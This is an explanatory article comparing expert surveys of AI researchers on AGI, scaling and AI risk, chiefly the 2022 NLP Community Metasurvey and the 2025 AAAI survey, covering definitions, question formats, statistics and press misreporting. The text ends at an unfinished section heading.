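# Are AI researchers polarised over AGI and scaling? How expert surveys on AI timelines and risk can be compared

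## AGI, scaling and the surveys that ask researchers about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, unlike programs built for a single job such as playing chess. Scaling is one proposed route to it, in which developers add computing power, data and larger models to existing methods instead of inventing new ones. AI researchers disagree about whether AGI deserves their attention and about how far scaling will go, and a series of surveys has tried to measure how many hold each view. Surveys of this kind are older than the term AGI. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

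### What the two terms cover

This definition of AGI is loose, and survey writers have made it more precise in different ways. Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, avoided the term AGI because they feared it would associate their questionnaire with one camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, kept the name HLMI but set a higher standard. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation.

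*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI more narrowly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A machine could meet this definition without being able to do physical work such as plumbing. The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

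At the other extreme, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, offered no definition of AGI. They ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. They expected some respondents to object to any definition, so they told each one to use the term as that person thought the community should use it. This avoids a dispute over the definition but makes the answers somewhat less clear, since two people who give opposite answers may have different machines in mind. Such differences explain some of the disagreement among experts but not all of it, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under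 human direction. People with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Scaling is easier to define than AGI. A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers scale it up by using more numbers, more text and more computing power, while leaving the basic design largely unchanged. Models built this way, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, were prominent when the Metasurvey went out in 2022. Many of their admirers cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform the alternatives. Opponents replied that language systems would need something that size alone does not supply, such as explicit grammatical structure or assumptions built in by experts.

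Claims about scaling vary in strength, and a researcher can accept the weakest without accepting the others. The weakest is that recent large models are a significant step towards AGI. Field asked respondents about a stronger claim, that existing methods can produce AGI. Michael and colleagues asked whether existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. That claim is strong in a different way and does not mention AGI.

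An opinion about scaling also doesn't settle an opinion about AGI. Calling AGI important is a judgement about priorities, whereas calling scaling sufficient is a technical prediction about one family of methods. A researcher might think that current systems lack some ingredient, such as the ability to learn from a few examples, but expect someone to find it within twenty years. She would reject the scaling claim and still want her colleagues to prepare for AGI. Another might put the chance of AGI this century at one in ten and think the stakes are high enough to make that important. Conversely, a researcher could believe that bigger models will handle every practical language task and still regard AGI as too vague an idea to plan around.

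### Four kinds of answer

Surveys have asked AI researchers for four kinds of answer: agreement with a statement, a date, a probability, and a ranking of concerns. Much of the confusion in reports about these surveys comes from treating one kind of answer as another.

Agreement is the simplest kind of answer to collect. Field asked respondents to rate statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with a neutral midpoint. Michael and colleagues left out the neutral option to make people take a side. Both scales give the percentage of respondents who agree with a statement, not the probability they assign to an outcome. If 40% of respondents agree that an AI catastrophe is plausible, each of them might put the chance of one at 3% and consider that high enough to be plausible.

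Each date in these surveys is tied to a probability. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI, and accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". A respondent who answered 2060 for 50% thought HLMI was as likely as not to arrive by then. Grace and colleagues put the question in this form to half of their respondents. They gave the rest a set of future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability of HLMI by each.

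The questions also come with conditions. When asking about HLMI, both teams told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a great war to halt research had to set that aside. Grace and colleagues asked when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. The Forecasting Research Institute split its AGI question in two. It asked how likely it is that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. A respondent who thinks AGI very unlikely can therefore still give a date for it.

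Survey probabilities are conditional more often than headlines suggest. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, then to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". If a respondent thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe if it does, her overall probability of a catastrophe by that route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, but the survey would record 10%.

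*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to quantities. It asked experts, for instance, what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low figure they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. The gap between the low and high figures measures how unsure that expert is, which an agree-or-disagree question cannot do.

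The best example of a survey that ranks concerns comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Each reply shows a person's top worry, but not how likely or grave that person thinks the other dangers are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues instead asked respondents to rate how much concern each of several scenarios deserved, so a respondent could rate them all as deserving extreme concern.

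O'Donovan and colleagues chose their question partly in protest against surveys that ask for forecasts. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in a science. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They write that AI researchers are experts in AI but may have no particular skill at forecasting, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth. The objection has some force against a single headline figure but much less against the full set of answers behind it, because a person who gives probabilities for three dates reveals more about her uncertainty than a person who names one worry.

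The four kinds of answer can diverge even for a single researcher. Without contradicting herself, she could agree that AGI should be a priority, give even odds of it by 2060, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, and name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is already here. A newspaper that reported only her extinction estimate would call her alarmed, and one that reported only her greatest worry would call her unconcerned about extinction.

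### Median and mean

The method used to reduce survey answers to a single number can matter as much as the choice of question. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Nine say 2% and one says 90%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. With ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which here is 2%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people: (9 × 2 + 90) / 10 = 10.8%. This is more than five times the median and is not close to anyone's estimate. If the tenth person had said 3% instead, the mean would be 2.1% and the median would still be 2%.

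The median and the mean are both valid summaries. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it does not depend on how far away the other answers are. The mean does, so a few extreme answers can change it a lot. A reader who has only one of the two cannot tell a group with a single dissenter from a group that is mildly worried throughout.

Extreme answers nearly always pull the mean date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later, because respondents can't put its arrival before the day of the survey but can put it a thousand years away. In Müller and Bostrom's results, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Both figures exclude respondents who answered "never". A mean can't include that answer, but a median can if "never" is treated as later than every date given.

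Surveys combine respondents' forecasts in different ways. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average curve reached 50%. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, but use means when respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians for the scenarios may not add up to 100%.

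### The surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey three times; *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a study of the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). LEAP is the only survey here that questions the same people every month. Besides experts, it includes members of the public and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

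| Survey | Year | Who was asked | How many answered | Kind of answer sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI; members of the Greek AI association; 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 of 549 | Dates, probabilities |
| AI Impacts, first round: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 21% of those invited | Dates, probabilities |
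| AI Impacts, second round: Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | Dates, probabilities |
| AI Impacts, third round: Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | Dates, probabilities, ratings of concern |
| The Metasurvey: Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues | 327 (480 including people outside the target group) | Agreement, and predictions of how many colleagues would agree |
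| UCL survey: O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv | 4,260 | Agreement, choices from lists, greatest worry |
| AAAI members' survey: AAAI | Published 2025 | The AAAI community, students included | 475 | Agreement, ratings of importance and likelihood |
| Field | Published 2025 | Machine learning authors and doctoral students, AI engineers, AI safety researchers | 111 of 1,090 | Agreement |
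| LEAP: Murphy and colleagues | Since June 2025 | Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy experts; also superforecasters and the public | Panel of 339 experts | Probabilities, dates, quantities |

Each survey's total number of respondents is an upper limit on how many people answered any one question. Grace and colleagues gave many of their questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% of its 475 respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

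This collection raises two questions. Are AI researchers polarised about AGI and scaling, meaning that their opinions form distinct and distant camps, or do some votes merely split almost evenly? And can these surveys be compared, when they differ in their definitions of AGI, the kind of answer requested and who responded?

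## How language researchers split on the importance of AGI

In the summary of their results, Michael and colleagues reported that language researchers were "split almost exactly in half" on the importance of AGI, based on a vote of 58% to 42%. To interpret this vote, readers need to know how they built the Metasurvey and what statement respondents saw, which was more specific than "AGI is important".

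### How the Metasurvey worked

Michael and colleagues modelled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, which began in 2009. In those surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on disputed questions in philosophy. In a companion survey, they asked philosophers to guess what their colleagues thought. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that the received wisdom in a field often reflects what people believe the majority thinks, which may differ from what the majority actually thinks. Michael and colleagues had the same worry about NLP. A young researcher might, for example, give up an important topic because she wrongly assumes that reviewers will not value it.

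The survey team looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about, especially those on which people seemed to see themselves as a minority or to take their own side for granted. The team drew up a long list of statements and voted on which to keep, aiming for about 30. The final questionnaire had 32, in six groups that ranged from the state of the field to ethics. In February and March 2022, the team tested drafts on about 26 people, mostly from American computer science and linguistics departments, asked them which statements seemed leading, and changed the wording in response.

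The team chose questions it expected to be disputed, so the number of close votes can't measure how divided the field is in general. Respondents largely agreed on some of these questions. For example, 89% agreed that NLP research had, on balance, been good for the world.

Each statement was worded to favour one side of its issue. Survey designers sometimes show half of their respondents a negated version to measure how much the wording affects answers, but Michael and colleagues decided against this because it would have complicated their analysis. So nobody knows how many respondents would have agreed that AGI should *not* be a priority, and the share could differ from 42%.

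Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team asked them to use the weak options even for the slightest leaning, so someone whose answer was "depends, leaning negative" would choose "weakly disagree". The published percentages combine weak and full agreement. For example, 30% of respondents agreed that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree".

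Respondents who didn't take a side could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they were insufficiently informed, or that they preferred not to say. Michael and colleagues left these answers out of their percentages. On every statement, fewer than 20% of respondents chose one of them, and on three quarters of the statements fewer than 10% did. The 58% support for the AGI statement is therefore a share of those who took a side. If 10% of respondents opted out of that statement, supporters would make up about 52% of all respondents. If 20% did, supporters would make up about 46% and would no longer be a majority.

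The decision to leave AGI undefined also makes the results harder to interpret. A researcher who considers the term meaningless could reasonably have called the question ill-posed, which excluded her from the percentages. She could also reasonably have disagreed that AGI should be a priority, which put her in the same 42% as colleagues who understand the term but expect AGI in a hundred years.

### The statements about AGI

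The 58% agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI, along with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers". This statement is about what one profession should study, and includes no prediction of whether or when AGI will arrive. A respondent could reject it because she thinks AGI is impossible or remote, or because she thinks it is urgent but a job for economists and security experts.

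In response to a second statement, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale machine learning models, such as language models, amounted to "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Only 17% accepted the Metasurvey's much stronger claim about scaling.

The two answers tend to go together. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% saw recent models as significant steps towards it. Among those who did not, 37% did. Combining these shares with the 58-to-42 vote gives the approximate size of four groups:

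| | Recent models are significant steps towards AGI | Recent models are not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority | 43% | 15% |
| AGI should not be | 16% | 26% |

The left-hand column adds up to 59%, slightly more than the published 57%, because of rounding and probably because some people took a side on only one of the two statements. About three respondents in ten accepted one statement and rejected the other. Both combinations make sense. For example, a researcher may see real progress towards AGI but think other people should deal with the consequences.

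Agreement was much higher on a statement that did not mention AGI. Of the respondents, 73% accepted that automation of labour through AI could plausibly bring economic and social change "on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution" within this century. Some writers define "transformative AI" by this level of change. Yet 23% of respondents accepted this statement and rejected AGI as a priority, although belief in such change is an obvious reason to treat it as one. They make up a little over half of everyone who rejected AGI as a priority.

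Michael and colleagues infer that NLP researchers can discuss the large-scale effects of their work without first settling the argument over AGI. This seems right, because large-scale automation doesn't require a general machine. Thousands of separate programs, each able to do one clerical task, could displace many clerks. Reporting that 42% of language researchers "dismiss AGI" would therefore overstate how many expect AI to leave society much as it is. At most 27% expected that, and that figure includes people who expect large changes short of an industrial revolution.

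The 73% figure has its own weakness because it depends on how respondents read the word "plausibly". Michael and colleagues concede that some may have read it as "possibly" and others as "probably", an enormous difference for an event of this size. They also suspect that people answering quickly may have replaced a hard question with an easier one. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution takes some knowledge of economic history, so a respondent may have unknowingly answered whether AI will soon make life very different, which takes much less.

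Respondents may also have answered partly to take sides. A researcher tired of grand talk about AGI might disagree that it should be a priority just to push back, even though she would be glad to see a few colleagues study it. Michael and colleagues therefore advise treating the answers as a mixture of belief and signalling.

Press reports left out much of this detail. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that 58% consider AGI a priority in NLP research, but did not mention that the priority was to *understand* its possible development, benefits and risks. Readers could easily conclude that most language researchers want to build AGI. The site also reported that 73% regard text automation as potentially problematic for society, but the survey statement was about the automation of labour in general and did not specify whether the resulting change would be good or bad.

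### Whether 58 to 42 is an even split

Supporters outnumbered opponents 58% to 42%, so "almost exactly in half" is a poor description of the split. In a random sample of about 300 people, the margin of error would be five to six points either way, so chance alone would rarely produce a 58% majority from an evenly divided population. The Metasurvey's sample was not random, and bias in who responded could have pushed the figure in either direction, which makes the true figure uncertain but is no reason to assume it was 50%.

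The phrase fits the other results in the same sentence of the abstract much better. Michael and colleagues grouped AGI with three disputes in which agreement came to 50% or 51%. Yet they described a result nearly identical to those on AGI as a majority, when 60% agreed that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern. In the introduction to the same preprint, they accurately wrote of "narrow majorities" on the two AGI statements. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they dropped the "almost" and wrote that respondents were "split in half".

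Michael and colleagues advised people writing for an NLP audience not to take either position on AGI for granted. That advice holds at 58% as well as at 50%, since about two in five readers would still not share an author's assumption that AGI is a serious concern. The difference between 58% and 50% matters more for judging whether opinion leans one way. The field already leaned modestly towards taking AGI seriously before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

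### Whether a language model could understand language

Language understanding was one of the questions that split respondents evenly, with 51% agreeing that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Michael and colleagues also left "understand" undefined. Many respondents complained that this made the question harder, but only 3% to 5% called any of the questions on understanding ill-posed.

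The statement claims only that a model that might exist one day, not GPT-3, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The 49% who disagreed were therefore taking a strong position, that no amount of text could be enough. One common argument for this position is that text alone does not connect words to the things they refer to. A researcher who accepts this argument could still believe that a model could understand language if it also learned from images or sensors, and agreement rose to 67% when the statement described such a model. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents apparently believe that a machine could learn to understand language from text but that text-only tests could not show that it had.

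Respondents were evenly split overall, but agreement varied widely between groups. Among men, 58% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 37% of women. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. US researchers were overrepresented relative to the membership of the field's main professional body, so a more representative sample might well have produced a small majority against. Still, the correlation between living in the United States and agreeing was weak, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Michael and colleagues did not establish what caused these gaps, though differences in training or research topic could explain part of them.

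### A later survey about "intelligence"

A more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, and 16.2% named creating intelligent technology as a goal of their own research. At first sight, these results suggest a sharp fall in enthusiasm.

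The 16.2% and the Metasurvey's 58% come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show that interest in AGI collapsed. Højer and colleagues asked people to choose the best descriptions of their own research goals from a list, and allowed more than one choice. 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1% chose creating practically useful technology. Michael and colleagues had asked what NLP researchers as a profession should treat as a priority. A researcher can think the profession should prioritise AGI while pursuing other goals in their own work.

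The two survey items also describe different activities. The Metasurvey statement was about understanding AGI and its risks, whereas the option in the later survey was about creating technology that meets the respondent's own notion of intelligence. A researcher who studies the dangers of AGI but hopes nobody builds it would agree with the Metasurvey statement and leave the later option blank. Michael and colleagues did not ask respondents about their personal goals, so there is no comparable 2022 figure to show whether the 16.2% is a decline. Højer and colleagues suspect that even 16.2% is too high, because people interested in intelligence were more likely to take part.

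The 29% is also hard to compare with the 57% who saw recent models as significant steps towards AGI, because a model can be a step towards a goal without achieving it. Respondents to the later survey had demanding standards for intelligence. More than 80% said that it involves generalisation (coping with new types of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning, and for each of these, more than half said that current systems lack it. Language-model chatbots were classed as intelligent by fewer respondents than ants were, but by more than amoebas were. When Højer and colleagues asked about future systems based on similar technology, agreement rose from 29% to about 40%. Someone who answered no for current systems but yes for future ones could consistently regard today's models as a significant step towards AGI.

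The later survey also had a different mix of respondents, including neuroscientists and psychologists, whom the Metasurvey did not target. About 56% of its student respondents considered current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. A different ratio of students to senior researchers would therefore have changed the overall percentage even if nobody had changed their mind.

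Højer and colleagues report that only 36% of their respondents ticked language understanding as something current systems lack, and they present this as a change from the even split in the 2022 Metasurvey. Opinion may well have moved in that direction, but the 36% is weak evidence for it, because people who leave a box unticked do not necessarily believe that systems have that ability. In the same list, 47% did not tick embodiment (a place in the physical world), although systems such as ChatGPT plainly have no body. Many respondents probably ticked only the gaps they thought important or felt sure about.

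Testing whether NLP researchers' views have changed would require repeating the Metasurvey with a similar group, and no team appears to have published such a repeat. Michael and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that opinions might have changed since they collected their answers, and they listed developments that could have shifted them either way. A group at Microsoft had argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a step towards AGI, and larger training sets had continued to improve performance. But the best models also relied on new training techniques, so their success did not show that scaling alone was enough.

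## What researchers say about scaling

People who argue about scaling often conflate three claims: that it is sufficient, that it contributes even if something else is also needed, and that researchers give it too much attention. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers about a version of each.

| Claim | What respondents judged | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is sufficient | Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will practically solve any important NLP problem, given resources that could exist this century | 17% |
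| Scaling contributes | Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| Scaling gets too much attention | The field currently focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |

### Why the three majorities are consistent

According to the sufficiency statement, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough for "any important real-world problem or application in NLP", so a single exception would make it false. For example, a respondent might think good translation is important for a language with a few thousand speakers and almost no written text, but doubt that enough data will ever exist. She would have to disagree with the statement, even if she expected scaling to solve everything else. The 83% who disagreed therefore include people who think scaling will fall just short as well as people who think it will fail badly. On average, respondents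 had expected 47% to agree, far more than did.

A researcher can reject sufficiency and still hold the other two majority views. Suppose she thinks that any future AGI will contain a large language model but will also need a way to keep learning after its training ends, which nobody has invented. She rejects sufficiency and accepts contribution. If she then sees most of her field's money and talent go into larger models and very little into the missing part, she will conclude that the field focuses too much on scale.

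Some respondents must have reasoned this way. The shares who dissented from each majority view (17%, 43% and 28%) add up to 88%, so at least 12% of respondents held all three views. The share could be as high as 57%. These limits are approximate because the published percentages leave out anyone who did not take a side.

In the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. Hardware and data scaling came second, with 27%, behind problem formulation and task design (deciding what a system should do), with 33%. More people therefore picked scaling as the most important source of progress than believed it would be enough.

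Some of the 72% who complained of too much focus on scale did so for reasons other than doubting that scaling works. Respondents who agreed with this complaint were also more likely to agree that private firms have too much influence over the field (a correlation of 0.43, the highest between any two questions in different parts of the survey) and to be concerned about the carbon footprint of large models (0.38). Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and 73% of the respondents worked in academia. A professor might object to scaling because she believes it works very well and therefore moves the important research to places where she can't do it.

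### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scale is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described the same pattern in several branches of AI. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress slowed and a more general method that could use much more computation overtook them. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used experts' knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computing, which researchers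 tend to overlook because a typical project is too short for it to matter.

Michael and colleagues described their sufficiency statement as a strong version of Sutton's lesson, and took the 17% as a sign that researchers in the field had accepted the lesson much less than they supposed. The inference is shaky, because Sutton did not say that existing techniques would be enough. His claim was about which kind of method works best in the long run, and he named search and learning as the two that can keep using more computation. A new learning algorithm would fit his argument. His own example of speech recognition counts against the sufficiency statement, because the best method was first a statistical technique called the hidden Markov model and later deep learning, and the later gains did not come from scaling up the older technique.

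Two other statements in the Metasurvey come closer to testing Sutton's argument. 50% of respondents agreed that explicit representations of language structure, grounded in linguistic theory, will be necessary to solve some important NLP problems. A diagram that marks the subject, verb and object of a sentence is one such representation. For the other statement, 51% agreed that "expert-designed strong inductive biases" will be necessary. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system favour some solutions over others before it has seen any data. The statement's examples included universal grammar (the theory that people are born with the basic principles of language) and symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit symbols by rules. About half of the respondents took Sutton's side on each of these statements, compared with 17% on the statement discussed earlier.

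Respondents who rejected sufficiency did not all agree on what else was needed. Of all respondents, 83% rejected sufficiency and 50% thought linguistic structure necessary, so roughly a third or more rejected sufficiency without thinking linguistic structure necessary. Some of them presumably thought a different built-in assumption was needed, and others a general method that nobody had yet found.

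Women were more likely than men to agree that linguistic structure would be necessary (65% against 42%). The gap on inductive biases was smaller (62% against 49%) and could be due to chance. The vote on inductive biases also depended on what respondents counted as a strong bias. Sutton himself noted that modern image-recognition networks keep convolution, a technique designed by human experts that applies the same small detector to every part of a picture. Respondents who considered convolution a strong bias had an easy reason to agree that those thinking of universal grammar lacked.

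Michael and colleagues were surprised by how many respondents expected linguistics to regain influence, and most of all that 61% thought at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results of the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. They pointed out that the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that description. Those systems took little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), all more than 50 years old.

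### The AAAI survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey, published in 2025, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That figure combines the two answers, so it could include both people who put the chance of success at 35% and people who put it at zero.

Of the 475 people who responded to the AAAI survey, 67% said their main affiliation was academia and 19% said it was a corporate research environment. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Because respondents chose which themes to answer, the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If the AGI theme was more popular than robots but less popular than reasoning, there were between about 110 and 200 sceptics.

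News outlets were less careful. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up *large language models* would achieve AGI. AAAI's phrase covers all current approaches, not just language models. This error probably makes the doubt look smaller than it was, since anyone who thinks all current approaches together will fall short should think the same of language models alone. The words "dead end" are a worse mistake, because they imply that scaling contributes nothing, when respondents only doubted that it would be enough.

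TechSpot wrote of "growing skepticism", although one survey cannot show growth. Fortune (2025) paired the result with a remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). The word "just" means that LeCun was denying that scaling is enough, and the survey result supports him. But Fortune contrasted both with forecasts by company leaders, including one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Someone who forecasts an early date need not assume that current methods will be enough, because they may expect new ones to arrive in time.

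Other answers in the AAAI survey suggest what respondents thought was missing. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% answered 50% or more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* called this a strong consensus, which is too strong a term for a split of about 62 to 38. There is also no agreed way to measure what fraction of a system is symbolic. Only people who chose the theme of reasoning answered the question, and 79% of them said the theme was relevant to their own research, so specialists in symbolic methods may well have been overrepresented. Among those who answered on factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important for improving it.

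Respondents had doubts about the route to AGI and limited enthusiasm for the goal. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of AAAI's respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. This doesn't conflict with the Metasurvey, in which a majority wanted NLP researchers to prioritise *understanding* AGI.

### Whether the two surveys agree

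The surveys' questions differ in almost every part, but their results look similar, with 83% against the view that scaling is enough in 2022 and 76% in the survey published in 2025.

| | Metasurvey | AAAI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Practical solutions to any important NLP problem | AGI |
| Methods | Established techniques of 2022 | Current approaches of 2024–25 |
| Resources or deadline | Whatever could exist this century | None in the quoted wording |
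| Answers | Agree or disagree, each in a weak and a full form | Degrees of likelihood |
| Respondents | Recent authors in NLP | AAAI community, students included |
| Against sufficiency | 83% | 76% |

The difference in goals matters most. An AGI could presumably translate, summarise and answer questions as well as people do, so someone who thinks scaling cannot even solve the important problems of language should usually doubt that it can produce AGI. But a researcher who doubts that scaling can produce AGI could still expect it to solve every practical problem in NLP, because a collection of excellent language programs might do that without amounting to AGI.

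If the same people had answered both questions at the same time, one would therefore expect more doubt about AGI than about NLP. The surveys found slightly less. Three years of rapid progress may have made some researchers more confident in scaling. The word "any" may also have increased disagreement in the Metasurvey, because a single language problem that scaling could not solve was enough to justify disagreeing, even if people can't solve it either. Or the two groups may have held different views to begin with. The published results cannot separate these explanations, so the seven-point difference is not evidence that confidence in scaling rose.

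In both surveys, a large majority of respondents rejected the idea that scaling is sufficient. Neither result is evidence that researchers think scaling is useless, and the Metasurvey found that a majority thought it contributes.

### What progress since 2022 implies

Language models can now finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Probably few of the researchers who took the Metasurvey in 2022 expected this so soon.

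On one reading, the sceptical majority was wrong. The leading systems are still neural networks that learn mostly from enormous quantities of text, and developers have kept adding computing power and data without first having to build in a theory of grammar. Larger versions of a familiar kind of machine solved problems that had seemed to need a different kind, much as Sutton would have predicted.

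On the other reading, the majority was right about *existing techniques*, because developers added new ones. The most important is large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. Unlike training a model to predict the next word of text people have written, this method can reward solutions that no person has written. Another new technique, which Michael and colleagues cited in 2023, is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging its own answers against written principles.

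This defence of the majority has a weakness, because reinforcement learning was already known in 2022. It had helped to produce the Go programs that Sutton discussed, and OpenAI had used it early that year to make GPT-3 follow instructions better. The Metasurvey itself, in its statement about steps towards AGI, named reinforcement learning and language modelling as examples of recent large-scale work. Whether the newer training methods count as "established existing techniques" depends on how narrowly one defines a technique, because reinforcement learning in general was established but the particular method that turns a language model into a capable programmer or mathematician was not.

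On balance, the record since 2022 counts more against the sceptics' positive predictions than against their rejection of the sufficiency statement. The systems that made the progress offer little support for those who expected the field to need explicit linguistic structure. Those who expected only some further invention can fairly say that one arrived. But it was a general learning method that can make use of more computation, so the record supports the Bitter Lesson whether or not the sufficiency statement is true.

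Supporters of symbolic methods can reasonably reply that language models also use symbolic systems. As AAAI describes, the models can call on outside tools designed by experts, such as calculators and formal reasoning systems. A model might test its mathematics with a proof-checking program, for example. But it uses the program as a tool, as a human mathematician might, and the Metasurvey's phrase "expert-designed strong inductive biases" fits assumptions built into how a model learns much better than it fits tools.

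The 2025 majority can less easily use the defence about new techniques. AAAI were already citing DeepSeek's work on teaching language models to reason by reinforcement learning, so the method was arguably one of the "current approaches" whose prospects respondents judged. But their prediction was about AGI, and people disagree about whether that has arrived. Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a Comment for *Nature* that it has, according to Johnson's account for the university. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now supply. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the opposing case that systems that surpass people at advanced mathematics still sometimes fail at primary-school problems, or when someone rewords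 a question. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI".

### Which statements evidence could settle

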